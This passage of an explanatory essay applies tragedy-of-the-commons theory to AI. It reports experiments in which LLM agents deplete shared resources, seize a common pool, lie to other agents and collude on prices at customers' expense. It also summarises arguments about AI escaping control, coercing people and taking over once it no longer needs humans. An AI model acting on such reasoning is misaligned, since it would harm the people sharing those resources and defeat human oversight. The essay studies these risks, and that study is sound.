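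The same agents that overused the reserve later had to buy more electricity from the grid. GPT's agents bought 17 kWh over a run, compared with about 1 kWh when replenishment could just match their needs. Grok's bought 28 kWh instead of 0.5, and Gemini's 40 instead of 6.5. At least 93 per cent of these purchases came in the second half of the run. Overuse also wore down the reserve, reducing its capacity by 5 to 7 kWh.

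Letting the models reason for longer cut Gemini's average deficit from 46 to 10 per cent but did not significantly change GPT's or Grok's. In another test, the researchers made the reserve replenish faster but raised demand in proportion, and all three models drained it again.

### Selfish or short-sighted

These results could mean only that restraint did not benefit a selfish agent, as on Hardin's pasture. To check, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what ideal planners would do with the same reserve. In one calculation, a single planner acted for the whole group. In the other, four selfish planners each optimized their own service and assumed the others would do the same. Both calculations treated a kWh bought from the grid as twice as bad as a kWh of demand switched off.

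The answer depends on the discount factor, which sets how much each round counts compared with the one before. At a discount factor of 0.95, even the four selfish planners preserved the reserve in every condition. At 0.90, they drained it when energy was scarce, with average deficits of 36 and 58 per cent, almost the same as Grok's. GPT's deficits matched those of selfish planners with a factor between 0.91 and 0.92. Because discounting compounds, a loss 20 rounds away counts for 36 per cent of a present loss at 0.95 and 12 per cent at 0.90.

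The agents acted like planners who were impatient as well as selfish, so selfishness alone does not explain the collapse. In the fishing model, by contrast, even far-sighted rivals depleted the stock. One likely reason for this difference is that a fleet gains from every extra fish, while an agent here has no use for more electricity than it needs.

The comparison describes what the agents did but cannot establish why. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve replenishes and a failure to coordinate would all produce the same pattern. The agents also did not know how long the run would last. An agent that sees a 10 per cent chance of the run ending after each round should value the future as if its discount factor were 0.90, and would expect about ten rounds. For such an agent, draining the reserve by round 14 could have been a sensible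 bet that turned out badly.

The benchmark for selfish planners is approximate because it covers only strategies that keep the same proportions throughout. Two of the three models were small, cheap versions, and larger ones might plan better. But the third, Grok 4.3, was not a small version, and it emptied the reserve soonest.

### Groups of 64

Many more than four AI assistants might share a website or a computing service. To study larger groups with less computation, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to describe strategies in words and then turn each one into a short program that could play without calling the model again. Half the prompts were for strategies that served the group, and half were for strategies that served the player.

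In their shared-resource game, a player can harvest at a normal rate or at double that rate. The stock recovers fully each round if everyone harvests at the normal rate, but it is gone after one round if everyone takes double. A player who alone takes double gets twice the immediate harvest whatever the size of the group, but reduces the next round's stock by 16 per cent in a group of four and by less than 1 per cent in a group of 64. Players see only how many others harvested at the normal rate in the last round, so they cannot identify who took double.

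Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, and who tended to copy users with higher earnings. They ran this for 2,000 generations, and did the same with a game about contributing to a public good and another about preventing a shared disaster. In the table, 0 per cent is the worst total outcome the players could produce and 100 per cent the best.

| Game | Outcome in groups of 4 | Outcome in groups of 64 | Users with cooperative strategies, groups of 4 | Users with cooperative strategies, groups of 64 |
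|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| Public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Shared disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

Small groups do better partly for the same reason that restrained viruses survived in separate patches. If half of all users choose cooperative strategies, on average one in sixteen groups of four will contain only cooperators, and they will earn enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 will almost never contain only cooperators.

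Even the largest groups, with 256 players, did well when every player used a cooperative strategy written by Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini, so size alone did not ruin the resource. Gemini's cooperative strategies were more suspicious of other players and achieved only half the possible benefit in groups of 64. The collapse came mainly from users copying whoever earned more, which rewards doing better than others. Real users may be slower to switch strategies, and their assistants might be able to negotiate.

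### One agent that can take everything

Concentrating control in one agent might reduce overuse, since a sole owner suffers all the losses it causes. Borah tested something close to this by giving one of the four agents more power. The pool holds $120, and whatever the agents leave in it doubles each round up to that limit. An ordinary agent can take up to $30 a round. A "boss" has the same $30 limit but chooses after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

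| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king | With a king who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Each figure comes from only five runs, so a single run changes it by 20 percentage points, but the overall decline is clear. Across all eleven models that Borah tested, a king reduced the survival rate by 73 per cent.

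Seizing the pool was usually a mistake, even for the king. An agent earns a third of what it takes out plus a quarter of what the group leaves in. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each from a full pool. If the king grabs the remaining $75, it earns $25 and the game ends. If it takes only $15, it earns $20 and the pool refills, so it can repeat this every round and earn $240 in total.

The agents had information on how many rounds remained, so uncertainty about the end cannot explain these collapses. Ignorance of the rules also explains little. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini gave a sustainable answer every time Borah asked how much to take, yet as king it took 96 per cent of what the others had left. GPT-4o behaved more like a prudent owner. In a run where the pool lasted, its king took little until the final round, then took a large share.

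### Playing without talk

The agents in the energy experiment could not discuss their plans, which may have contributed to the collapse. When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly conversations from GovSim, overuse of the resource by four of the more successful models rose by 22 per cent. Most of those conversations had produced a catch limit at or below the sustainable level.

Agents can also sustain a shared resource without communicating if something else leads them to the same plan. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim on Qwen3.5-35B with no communication between agents. With a standard prompt, the resource lasted an average of 26.5 per cent of the 12 rounds. It lasted 85.2 per cent when they prompted each agent to work out whether what one agent takes is lost to the rest, and then to find a division of the resource for the whole group. Asking the agents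 to predict one another's moves raised the figure only to 32.2 per cent, because an agent that expected the others to harvest had a reason to harvest first.

All five agents in these GovSim runs used the same model, which makes it easier for them to settle on the same division independently. The four agents in the energy experiment were also copies of one model, but they still failed to act as one owner. Yuan and colleagues did not run a version with communication, so their figures do not measure how much it would have helped.

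Communication also lets agents deceive each other. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which players build industry and armies while using up a shared biosphere. Letting agents announce their next attacks made extinction less likely, although they kept fighting and sometimes lied about their plans without being permitted to. Showing them the current state of the biosphere made them use up less of it.

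### Laws that the agents write themselves

The laboratory groups that chose their own fines came close to the best possible result, and Rehm gave agents similar powers. After each month's fishing, an agent could propose a law, written as a short computer program, that might limit catches, redistribute fish or expel a member. Software tested the law on a copy of the game, and then the agents voted. Any law that won a majority ran automatically every month from then on.

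When the lake could feed everyone, nobody starved in 75 per cent of runs with these laws, compared with 52.5 per cent without them. There were 40 runs of each kind, and the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

In the harshest version, the lake gradually deteriorates until it supplies only 28 tonnes a month, enough for four agents but not for five. At least one agent starved in every run without laws and in 39 in 40 runs with them. The agents often proposed expelling a member, which would have saved the rest, but they voted down nearly all such laws when the preview named the agent who would have to leave.

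Rehm then held repeated votes on a single expulsion law and varied how the ballot presented it. The law passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the member to be expelled and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in some later crisis. Two other changes each prevented starvation in 11 of the 40 runs. One let the models reason at greater length, and all 11 of those groups reduced their membership. The other started the group with a stock of 100 tonnes, and ten of the 11 kept all five members by sharing it out.

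### Pricing algorithms that learn restraint

Algorithms competing as sellers have also learned to hold back without being told to. Two shops that both charge a high price share something valuable, because each can keep charging it only while the other doesn't undercut it. A shop that cuts its price immediately wins customers from its rival, much as a fleet that overfishes catches more fish this season.

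In 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs began by trying prices at random and gradually shifted towards those that earned the most over time. They had access to one another's latest prices but could not communicate. With two sellers, prices settled well above the competitive level, and the programs typically made 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. More sellers made this harder, as more fleets do in the fishing model, but prices stayed above the competitive level even with four.

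To find out what kept prices high, the economists forced one program to cut its price for one round. Its rival cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price over the next several rounds. The price war punishes the seller that undercut, and the return to high prices rewards both for stopping.

Suppose each seller earns 10 a round at the high price and 4 at the competitive price, and a seller that undercuts earns 16 for one round, a gain of 6. If five rounds at the competitive price follow, the seller earns 6 less in each, a total loss of about 26 at a discount factor of 0.95. If the rival never responds, the seller loses nothing by undercutting. The agents in the energy experiment could not punish overuse this way because they never learned who had taken too much, and draining the reserve further would have hurt everyone.

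Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would take far too long in most real markets. Language models don't need that practice. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market and instructed them to seek long-term profit. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how much more they charged, and the agents that charged the most wrote more often about avoiding price wars.

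This restraint preserves the sellers' profits at their customers' expense, so regulators try to prevent it, although they encourage the same behaviour among fishing fleets. AI systems that learned to respect one another's claims on a power grid could likewise harm the people who use the grid.

### How far the simulations apply

A language model keeps running when a simulated reserve is empty. The agents in these experiments depended on the resource only because their instructions gave them a goal that required it. The results are therefore stronger evidence about how models pursue such a goal than about what an AI would do to keep itself running. Real storage also works differently, since being half full does not make a battery recharge faster. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that this difference limits how directly their findings apply to real energy systems.

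The choice of simulation can affect the result as much as the choice of model. In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025) simulated farmers who share the water of the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia, and compared several ways of modelling their decisions. The methods produced very different collective behaviour. Changing the farmers' payoffs in one of the models also influenced them more than telling language models to be altruistic or rational. The prompt that worked so well for Yuan and colleagues told agents how to analyse the problem rather than what character to have.

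Models may also recognise the problem, recall its moral, and show more restraint in a test than they would in an unfamiliar situation. Hardin's pasture is a standard textbook example, so they have almost certainly read about it. Recognition cannot have helped much in GovSim, because the models did worse on the pasture than on the lake, but newer models may be better at recognising the problem. A fairer test would hide the same problem inside an ordinary task, such as several agents scheduling jobs on a shared computer that slows down when overloaded.

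## The conditions under which restraint held, and whether AI systems would meet them

The users in all nine cases depended on a shared environment, but only some of them preserved it.

| Users | What they depended on | Did restraint hold? | What produced or prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers in models of evolution | A resource that can collapse | Only in some models | A private cost of greed stopped selection before the collapse |
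| Bacteria and yeast | Food that costly enzymes release | Not in *P. aeruginosa*, but mostly in yeast | Yeast producers keep a little extra sugar, while the bacterial producers kept nothing extra |
| Fishing fleets | Fish stocks | Not for northern cod, but many closely managed stocks have recovered | Catch limits, where governments set them low enough and enforced them |
| Farmers, vets and doctors | Pests and bacteria that treatments still kill | In Arizona and China but not in much of India, with mixed results for antibiotics | Refuges of ordinary cotton, some of them accidental |
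| Viruses | Living hosts | In the T4 experiment, when viruses moved only short distances | Greedy viruses ran out of hosts nearby |
| Laboratory groups | A joint fund or a commons | Often | Talk, known thresholds and fines that the group chose |
| Data centres | The power grid | Not in Virginia in 2024 or 2026 | Backup power spared each site most of the harm |
| AI companies | The web and open-source software | In part | Blocks, lawsuits and payments helped, but stored copies weakened the incentive |
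| AI agents | Simulated fish, money and energy | Mostly when supplies were ample or groups small | Short-sighted play, large groups and agents that could take everything |

### What restraint required

Users preserved a resource most reliably when they bore much of the damage themselves, as beekeepers do with their hives. The share they must bear depends on how much they would gain from overuse. Yeast that produce sugar keep only about 1 per cent of what they release, but that is often enough to stop non-producers from displacing them. Chinese cotton farmers bore almost none of the harm from pest resistance, but they still reversed it because the seed that helped was also cheaper.

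Each user bears a larger share of the damage when there are fewer users. *Harvesting the Commons* presents a model in which a commons without rules survives if its users are few relative to the cost of harvesting, and those users harvest it at the best rate for the group. With many users, it suffers Hardin's tragedy. But small groups also failed, including the four AI agents with an energy reserve and half the laboratory groups facing a 90 per cent risk of loss. Colin Clark showed that even a sole owner may prefer to kill off a species that reproduces slowly.

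Patience matters most when a resource regrows slowly. Patience among rivals would have saved the energy reserve but not the fish in the fishing model, because a fleet always gains from a larger catch. An AI system whose goal has no natural limit, such as running as many copies of itself as possible, would be more like the fleet.

Warnings helped when the users themselves would have lost a lot by ignoring them, as in the laboratory groups that knew the threshold exactly. The data centres in Virginia also had a clear warning, but each bore little of the damage. A resource's decline also has to be visible in time, and the northern cod's was not.

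Rules worked best where users had helped to write them and someone could check that users followed them. In India, a legal requirement to plant refuges was not enough. In the T4 virus, separate patches produced restraint without any rules, though dividing a population does not always have that effect.

An alternative to a shared environment helps protect it if users leave before they have ruined it. Boats, for example, leave a fishing ground that is no longer profitable, which can spare the last fish. But an alternative does harm if it lets users ignore the ruin. A data centre with backup power, for example, leaves the grid when its departure does the most harm.

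### Repeated play

Several of these conditions matter because the same users meet repeatedly. In a prisoner's dilemma over a shared environment, two users each choose whether to hold back or overuse it. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both overuse, each earns 1. If only one overuses, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single meeting, each does better by overusing, whatever the other does.

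Now let them play indefinitely, and let each threaten to overuse for good once the other has done so. With a discount factor of *δ*, holding back for ever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). Overusing brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint therefore pays when

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2.

The threat is weaker when overuse is hard to spot. If the other user notices it with probability *q* in each round, the condition becomes *δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*). With a one-in-ten chance of detection, *δ* has to be at least 0.91. Good monitoring can make up for a lack of patience. If a website can seldom trace a disguised crawler, the threat would work only on a very patient company.

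The threat in this example is fairly credible, because overusing is the best response to a rival that overuses. As with the fishing fleets, it is less effective if the cheat expects forgiveness. It also fails if both users know which round will be the last. Neither then has a reason to hold back in that round, so the threat of overuse there can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even when the condition holds, restraint is only one possible outcome. Two users who overuse from the beginning have no reason to stop, since neither gains by holding back alone.

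### When the environment changes the incentives

The payoffs in that example stay the same however badly the two users treat the environment, but in reality depletion changes them. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) models this effect in a population where the more successful strategy spreads. In the model, *x* is the share of users who hold back and *n* is the state of the environment, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich).

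rate of change of *n* = *n*(1 − *n*)(*θx* − (1 − *x*))

Each user who holds back restores the environment *θ* times as fast as each of the others degrades it. If *θ* is 2, the environment improves whenever more than a third of users hold back.

*Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) describes such games by four incentives. In a rich environment, a user may gain by leading a "gold rush" (being the first to overuse) or by following one that everybody else has joined. In a depleted environment, a user may gain by leading an "environmental movement" (being the first to hold back) or by following one.

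With the payoffs from the repeated game, leading a gold rush is worth 5 − 3 = 2 and following one is worth 1 − 0 = 1. If *θ* is 2, the outcome depends on the incentives in the depleted environment.

| Gain from leading an environmental movement | Gain from following one | What happens to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | It settles at 0.43 on the scale from 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 3 | It swings ever more widely between rich and depleted |
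| −0.5 | 3 | It collapses |

The environment collapses in the last row because nobody gains by being the first to hold back, even though everybody would gain by doing so after others had. Weitz and colleagues conclude that averting the tragedy requires a reward for holding back in a depleted environment while others still overuse it.

That reward does not guarantee a stable recovery. When all four incentives are positive, the environment cycles if the product of the two gains from following exceeds the product of the two gains from leading, as in the middle row, where 1 × 3 is more than 2 × 1. A strong incentive to follow makes users switch together, so they all hold back until the environment is rich and then all overuse it again. A real resource with a collapse threshold might not survive the first deep decline.

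In the model by Weitz and colleagues, only the users' behaviour changes the environment. Tilman and colleagues studied resources that regrow and pollution that decays by itself, and found that cycles then also require the environment to respond slowly compared with how fast users change their behaviour. Their simplest fishery has no cycles. A boat gains the same from fishing harder whether or not others do it, so it never gains more by following others than by switching first, and the fleet settles into a stable mix of heavy and light fishing. Cycles can appear if boats become more efficient as more of them use the same method. When nobody gains by being the first to switch, whether to restraint or to greed, the starting point determines whether the population ends up restrained or greedy.

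Weak enforcement can also lead to cycles of restraint and cheating. In *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons*, users hold back while the resource is scarce and cheat more as it recovers, because inspections are few and punishments are light.

One restrained group can offset only a limited amount of overuse by others. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) adds several greedy populations to a restrained one that can sustain the resource alone. The resource collapses once the greedy populations together extract it faster than the restrained one can restore it. Suppose the restrained population can restore 6 units in a given time and each greedy one extracts 2.5. The resource can survive two greedy populations but not three. With four, one stopping alone would not save it, because the other three would still extract 7.5. When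 greedy populations choose how much to extract, the resource declines as their number grows, although in some settings it never runs out.

For AI systems, much depends on whether a shortage rewards whoever holds back first. Rising electricity prices can do this, since a data centre that cuts its use saves money even if no other site follows. A voltage dip penalises restraint, because a site that stays connected puts its own computers at risk. Software can change its behaviour in seconds, while a power grid or a forest may take years to rebuild. That difference would make cycles more likely under the condition on speed that Tilman and colleagues found.

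### How long AI will need people

The supply-chain argument stops applying once AI is self-sufficient. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) writes that if every human suddenly died, a self-sufficient population of AI systems would have to run power plants, repair buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips, and find new materials as old sources ran out. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

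Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, expects AI to take much longer to stop needing humans. He and Cotra debate the reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee sees less than a 10 per cent chance of it happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. His median estimate is 50 years. A delivery robot he reported on worked well six years earlier but still had not become common. Robots wear out, and one that needs a new elbow motor every week costs too much to keep running. Human hands also have touch and dexterity that today's robots lack.

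Cotra thinks control software limits robots more than their bodies do, and expects general-purpose software to take over many physical tasks at around the same time. Cotra and Lee also disagree about unwritten know-how. Lee suspects the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry disappeared. Cotra replies that companies have a strong commercial reason to train AI on those skills, and that capable systems could learn others from textbooks and by trial and error.

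Human labour could become much less important to AI before AI can do without it. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Even 50 million is about 0.6 per cent of the world's population, so dependence gives an AI a reason to protect far fewer people than the supply-chain argument suggests. Cotra wants researchers to track the number over time, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might manage with willing helpers or coercion. She also thinks AI systems could take control of the world while they still depended on people for physical work. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI directs workers through cameras and earpieces, though he expects the AI would need far more than a thousand workers and hopes they would refuse.

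AI's dependence on people can end without any AI planning it. Cotra expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to automate production because it saves money and lets them expand faster. Lee expects specialised machines to do perhaps 99 per cent of many jobs, with a person on site for the rest. People would then be needed for longer, but each would be easier to replace.

In the repeated game, an AI that expects to stop depending on people has less reason for restraint even while it still depends on them. Suppose it values next year at 0.95 of this year and sees a 50% chance of no longer needing people by then. If its earlier conduct has no consequences for it once it stops needing them, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. This is just below the 0.5 that restraint required in the example, even though the AI is fairly patient.

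### Races with new territory ahead

Competitors can also escape the consequences of overuse by moving to new territory. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson considered colonists who spread from one star system to the next. Selection at the frontier favours whoever arrives first, regardless of what they leave behind.

Suppose thrifty colonists use a tenth of each site's resources to launch the next expedition and take 100 years to reach a new site, while wasteful colonists use nine-tenths and take 90 years. After 900 years, the wasteful colonists have reached their tenth new site and the thrifty ones only their ninth. The wasteful colonists claim every new site first and leave nearly exhausted ones behind.

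In the T4 experiment, greedy viruses were at a disadvantage after killing their hosts because the neighbouring wells were often empty too. On a frontier, there is always a fresh site ahead, so dividing the environment into patches no longer favours restraint. Colonists who could defend a site and planned to stay would have more reason to conserve it. A company that can keep building data centres wherever power is still available has a weaker incentive than frontier colonists to use up a site and move on, as long as finding new sites is easier than maintaining old ones.

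### Wild animals or domestic ones

Selection among AI systems could also favour overuse on Earth. In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would produce selfish AI. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that successors resemble their predecessors and that some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three conditions. He expects companies and governments to adopt the systems that best help them beat their rivals, and those systems to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules.

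In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same conditions. Many breeds have become gentle and obedient because people kept aggressive dogs from breeding. Developers likewise decide which AI models to copy, change or abandon, so a system that frightened its users would tend to disappear. Developers can also redesign a model completely or borrow an idea from a competitor, whereas natural selection mostly works through small inherited changes.

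This reply depends on what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that people also breed fighting dogs, and that an army could select AI systems for lethality. For civilian products, they point out that flying became safer, with help from regulation, despite fierce competition between airlines. But passengers die in crashes, so they have a strong reason to avoid dangerous airlines. Someone choosing a chatbot pays almost none of what its crawlers' traffic costs Wikipedia. Customers can therefore select for AI that treats them well but still degrades an environment they share with everyone else.

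Boudry and Friederich also consider AI that hides its selfishness until it has escaped human control. They answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, and that selection among obedient systems does not explain how it became selfish. They leave aside a separate argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Their case against Hendrycks therefore leaves open whether advanced AI will seek power for some other reason.

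They agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour the most aggressive AI systems if such systems went "feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power. But they think it more plausible that very intelligent systems would plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. Planning would give each system more control over its successors, but the systems would still compete, and one that planned to take more could gain a lead over one that planned to take less.

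### Far-sighted AI among rivals

Davey Morse hopes that a far-sighted superintelligence will treat all life as part of itself. Such a system would count everyone's losses as its own, so it would weigh all the damage it caused instead of only a share. That would give it a clear reason to limit its grazing on Hardin's pasture, even with many other users.

Morse expects this attitude partly because a variety of living things provides insurance against catastrophe. Suppose that preserving life would eliminate a yearly risk *p* of losing everything. For a system with a steady income and a discount rate *d*, this insurance is worth the share *p*/(*p* + *d*) of that income. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, a system with a discount rate of 5 per cent should spend up to about 2 per cent of its income. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the figure is 9 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it is half. An extremely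 patient system could therefore be justified in spending a great deal on protection, if variety really did reduce the risk that much.

However, a rival that skips the insurance can grow faster. Suppose two systems would each grow by 10 per cent a year if they reinvested all their income, but one spends 9 per cent of its income on insurance. After a century, the uninsured system is about 2.3 times as large as the insured one, and the chance that the catastrophe has struck is still under 10 per cent. A superintelligence might foresee the long-run danger without waiting for selection to eliminate reckless rivals, but it would still have to survive until the danger mattered. Even then, in the model by Vahmian and Paarporn, its restraint would save the shared environment only if it could repair the damage from the others' overuse.

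### Copies, commitments and mergers

AI systems may have ways to cooperate that people and bacteria lack. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and copies that valued one another's success as much as their own would behave like very close relatives. In the example where an act gains the taker 3 and does 20 of damage, split among ten users, each user bears only 2 of the damage and so gains by acting. A user that also cares about one copy of itself counts 4, which exceeds the gain of 3. Five pairs of copies would therefore leave the environment alone, although ten separate users would ruin it.

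Running the same model does not make agents share a goal, as the energy experiment with four copies showed. Copies might still cooperate if each expected the others to decide exactly as it did, because then either all of them would overuse the resource or none would. Copies in GovSim coordinated without talking, but they coordinated much better when a prompt led them to look for a division that suited the whole group.

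Different companies will also want their own copies to serve different customers. Two copies negotiating for rival firms may have less in common, for this purpose, than two different models working for the same firm. The similarity that helps copies agree can also make them fail at the same time, as the data centres in Virginia did.

Commitments that others can check could help rivals that do not share a goal. In the repeated game, raising the chance of detection from one in ten to certainty lowers the discount factor needed for restraint from 0.91 to 0.5. A promise to use no more than 100 megawatts can be checked with a meter, but a promise to look after the grid is much harder to check because it concerns what an AI will do in situations that have not yet arisen. Boudry and Friederich note that engineers understand deep-learning systems far less well than they understand aircraft or nuclear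 reactors. Even a system whose software everybody could inspect might therefore be unable to prove how it would behave. Rules on measurable conduct, such as the Texas requirement to stay connected during a dip, look more practical.

Merging the users into one controller would remove the conflict between them. This would work best when the environment recovers quickly and the controller understands its condition. Even then, it would not guarantee restraint, as Clark's calculation and the experiments with unequal AI agents showed.

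A merger also removes some protections. A single controller has no rival to punish it, and if it manages everything the same way, no separate patch survives its mistakes. Its restraint would benefit people only if it preserved an environment they could live in.

### An environment for machines

An AI system that looks after its surroundings may gradually make them better for machines and worse for people. Remmelt, who writes about AI risk, argues that any self-sufficient AI would eventually do this whatever its goals were, and calls the process "substrate-needs convergence". The substrate is the physical material the AI is made of.

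The argument starts from the fact that hardware breaks down, so a self-sufficient AI has to keep producing replacement parts, along with the mines, chemical plants and factories that supply them. The parts and their software will vary, and each has side effects on its surroundings. Some side effects happen to help the same kind of part survive or multiply, so those parts become more common. The machinery therefore changes the world towards conditions that suit it, even if no component has that goal.

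Computer hardware and people need different environmental conditions. Human bodies work only within a narrow range of temperatures because life depends on continuous chemical reactions. Computer hardware is useful partly because it hardly reacts with anything, so it tolerates a much wider range. For example, dry air with little oxygen would slow corrosion in machines, but people could not breathe it.

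Remmelt accepts that an AI would try to detect and correct harmful changes, but thinks it could never catch all their effects. The effects it missed would accumulate, just as resistant bollworms multiply once a toxin has killed the rest. Remmelt cites an estimate that this would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. On this account, selection could work this quickly because machines can reuse existing software and produce new hardware within months.

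A critic replied under the post that deliberate engineering works much faster than selection, and that an AI could run many copies that regularly checked one another's entire software and shut down any that had changed. Remmelt answered that such checks can correct a flipped bit in a file but cannot reliably catch more complicated failures, such as unexpected interactions between automated factories.

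The strength of the checks depends on whether they fail independently. If five checks each miss one fault in 100 and their errors are unrelated, only one fault in 10 billion will get past all five. If the checkers are copies with the same blind spot, the fifth may miss everything the first one missed. Checking that software matches the original also does not prevent harm that the original causes.

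Boudry and Friederich's argument also counts against Remmelt's conclusion. An AI that designs its parts deliberately and makes them in a few standard types leaves less variation for blind selection to work on. In the post, Remmelt asserts that no control system could contain the remaining effects and refers readers to a longer essay for the reasons. Without that claim, extinction could result from self-sufficient AI but does not follow from it.

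A more modest concern is that an AI could deliberately alter the environment to keep its machines running well, even if it stayed in full control. The critic suggested that an AI that wanted to protect people could keep most of its infrastructure on planets where they do not live, or shut itself down if it found no safe way to continue. Either choice would require the AI to give something up, so it would need a reason to value people after it had stopped depending on them.
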